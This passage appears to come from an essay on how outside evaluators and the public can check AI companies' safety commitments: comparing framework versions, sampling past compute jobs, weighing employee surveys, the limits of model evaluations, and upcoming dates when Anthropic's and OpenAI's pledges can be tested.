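Anyone can catch some of these tricks by saving a company's safety framework on the day it appears and comparing it with the next version. But only someone inside can tell whether a "safety" cluster is really being used to train a chatbot to be more polite. An evaluator with employee-like access could check this by sampling the jobs that ran in a few randomly chosen past weeks, which the company would find hard to prepare for.

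Given what Guiso and colleagues found, staff answers deserve more weight than they usually get, but only if employees feel free to answer honestly. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three researchers whom OpenAI fired, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition on pacing AI development. If the fear they describe among their former colleagues is widespread, it would be hard to tell whether reassuring answers to a survey at OpenAI this winter were sincere or given out of fear.

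Evaluations have limits even when nobody is gaming them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the specific settings where researchers test a model. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the results become less accurate as testing moves from single models to groups of agents. An honest evaluator with full access could therefore confirm that a lab kept all its promises and still not know whether its next model was safe.

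Outsiders can already plan when to check some commitments. On 5 November 2026, McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish an analysis of how fast it is progressing and where it stands against its safety framework. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already written that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the framework's "dramatic acceleration" threshold, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If Anthropic's analysis agrees with her, readers can see what the company does next, and if it disagrees, they can see whether the company releases enough evidence for METR to respond. The four-year period for OpenAI's 20% pledge ends in July 2027, when anyone can ask for the figures.
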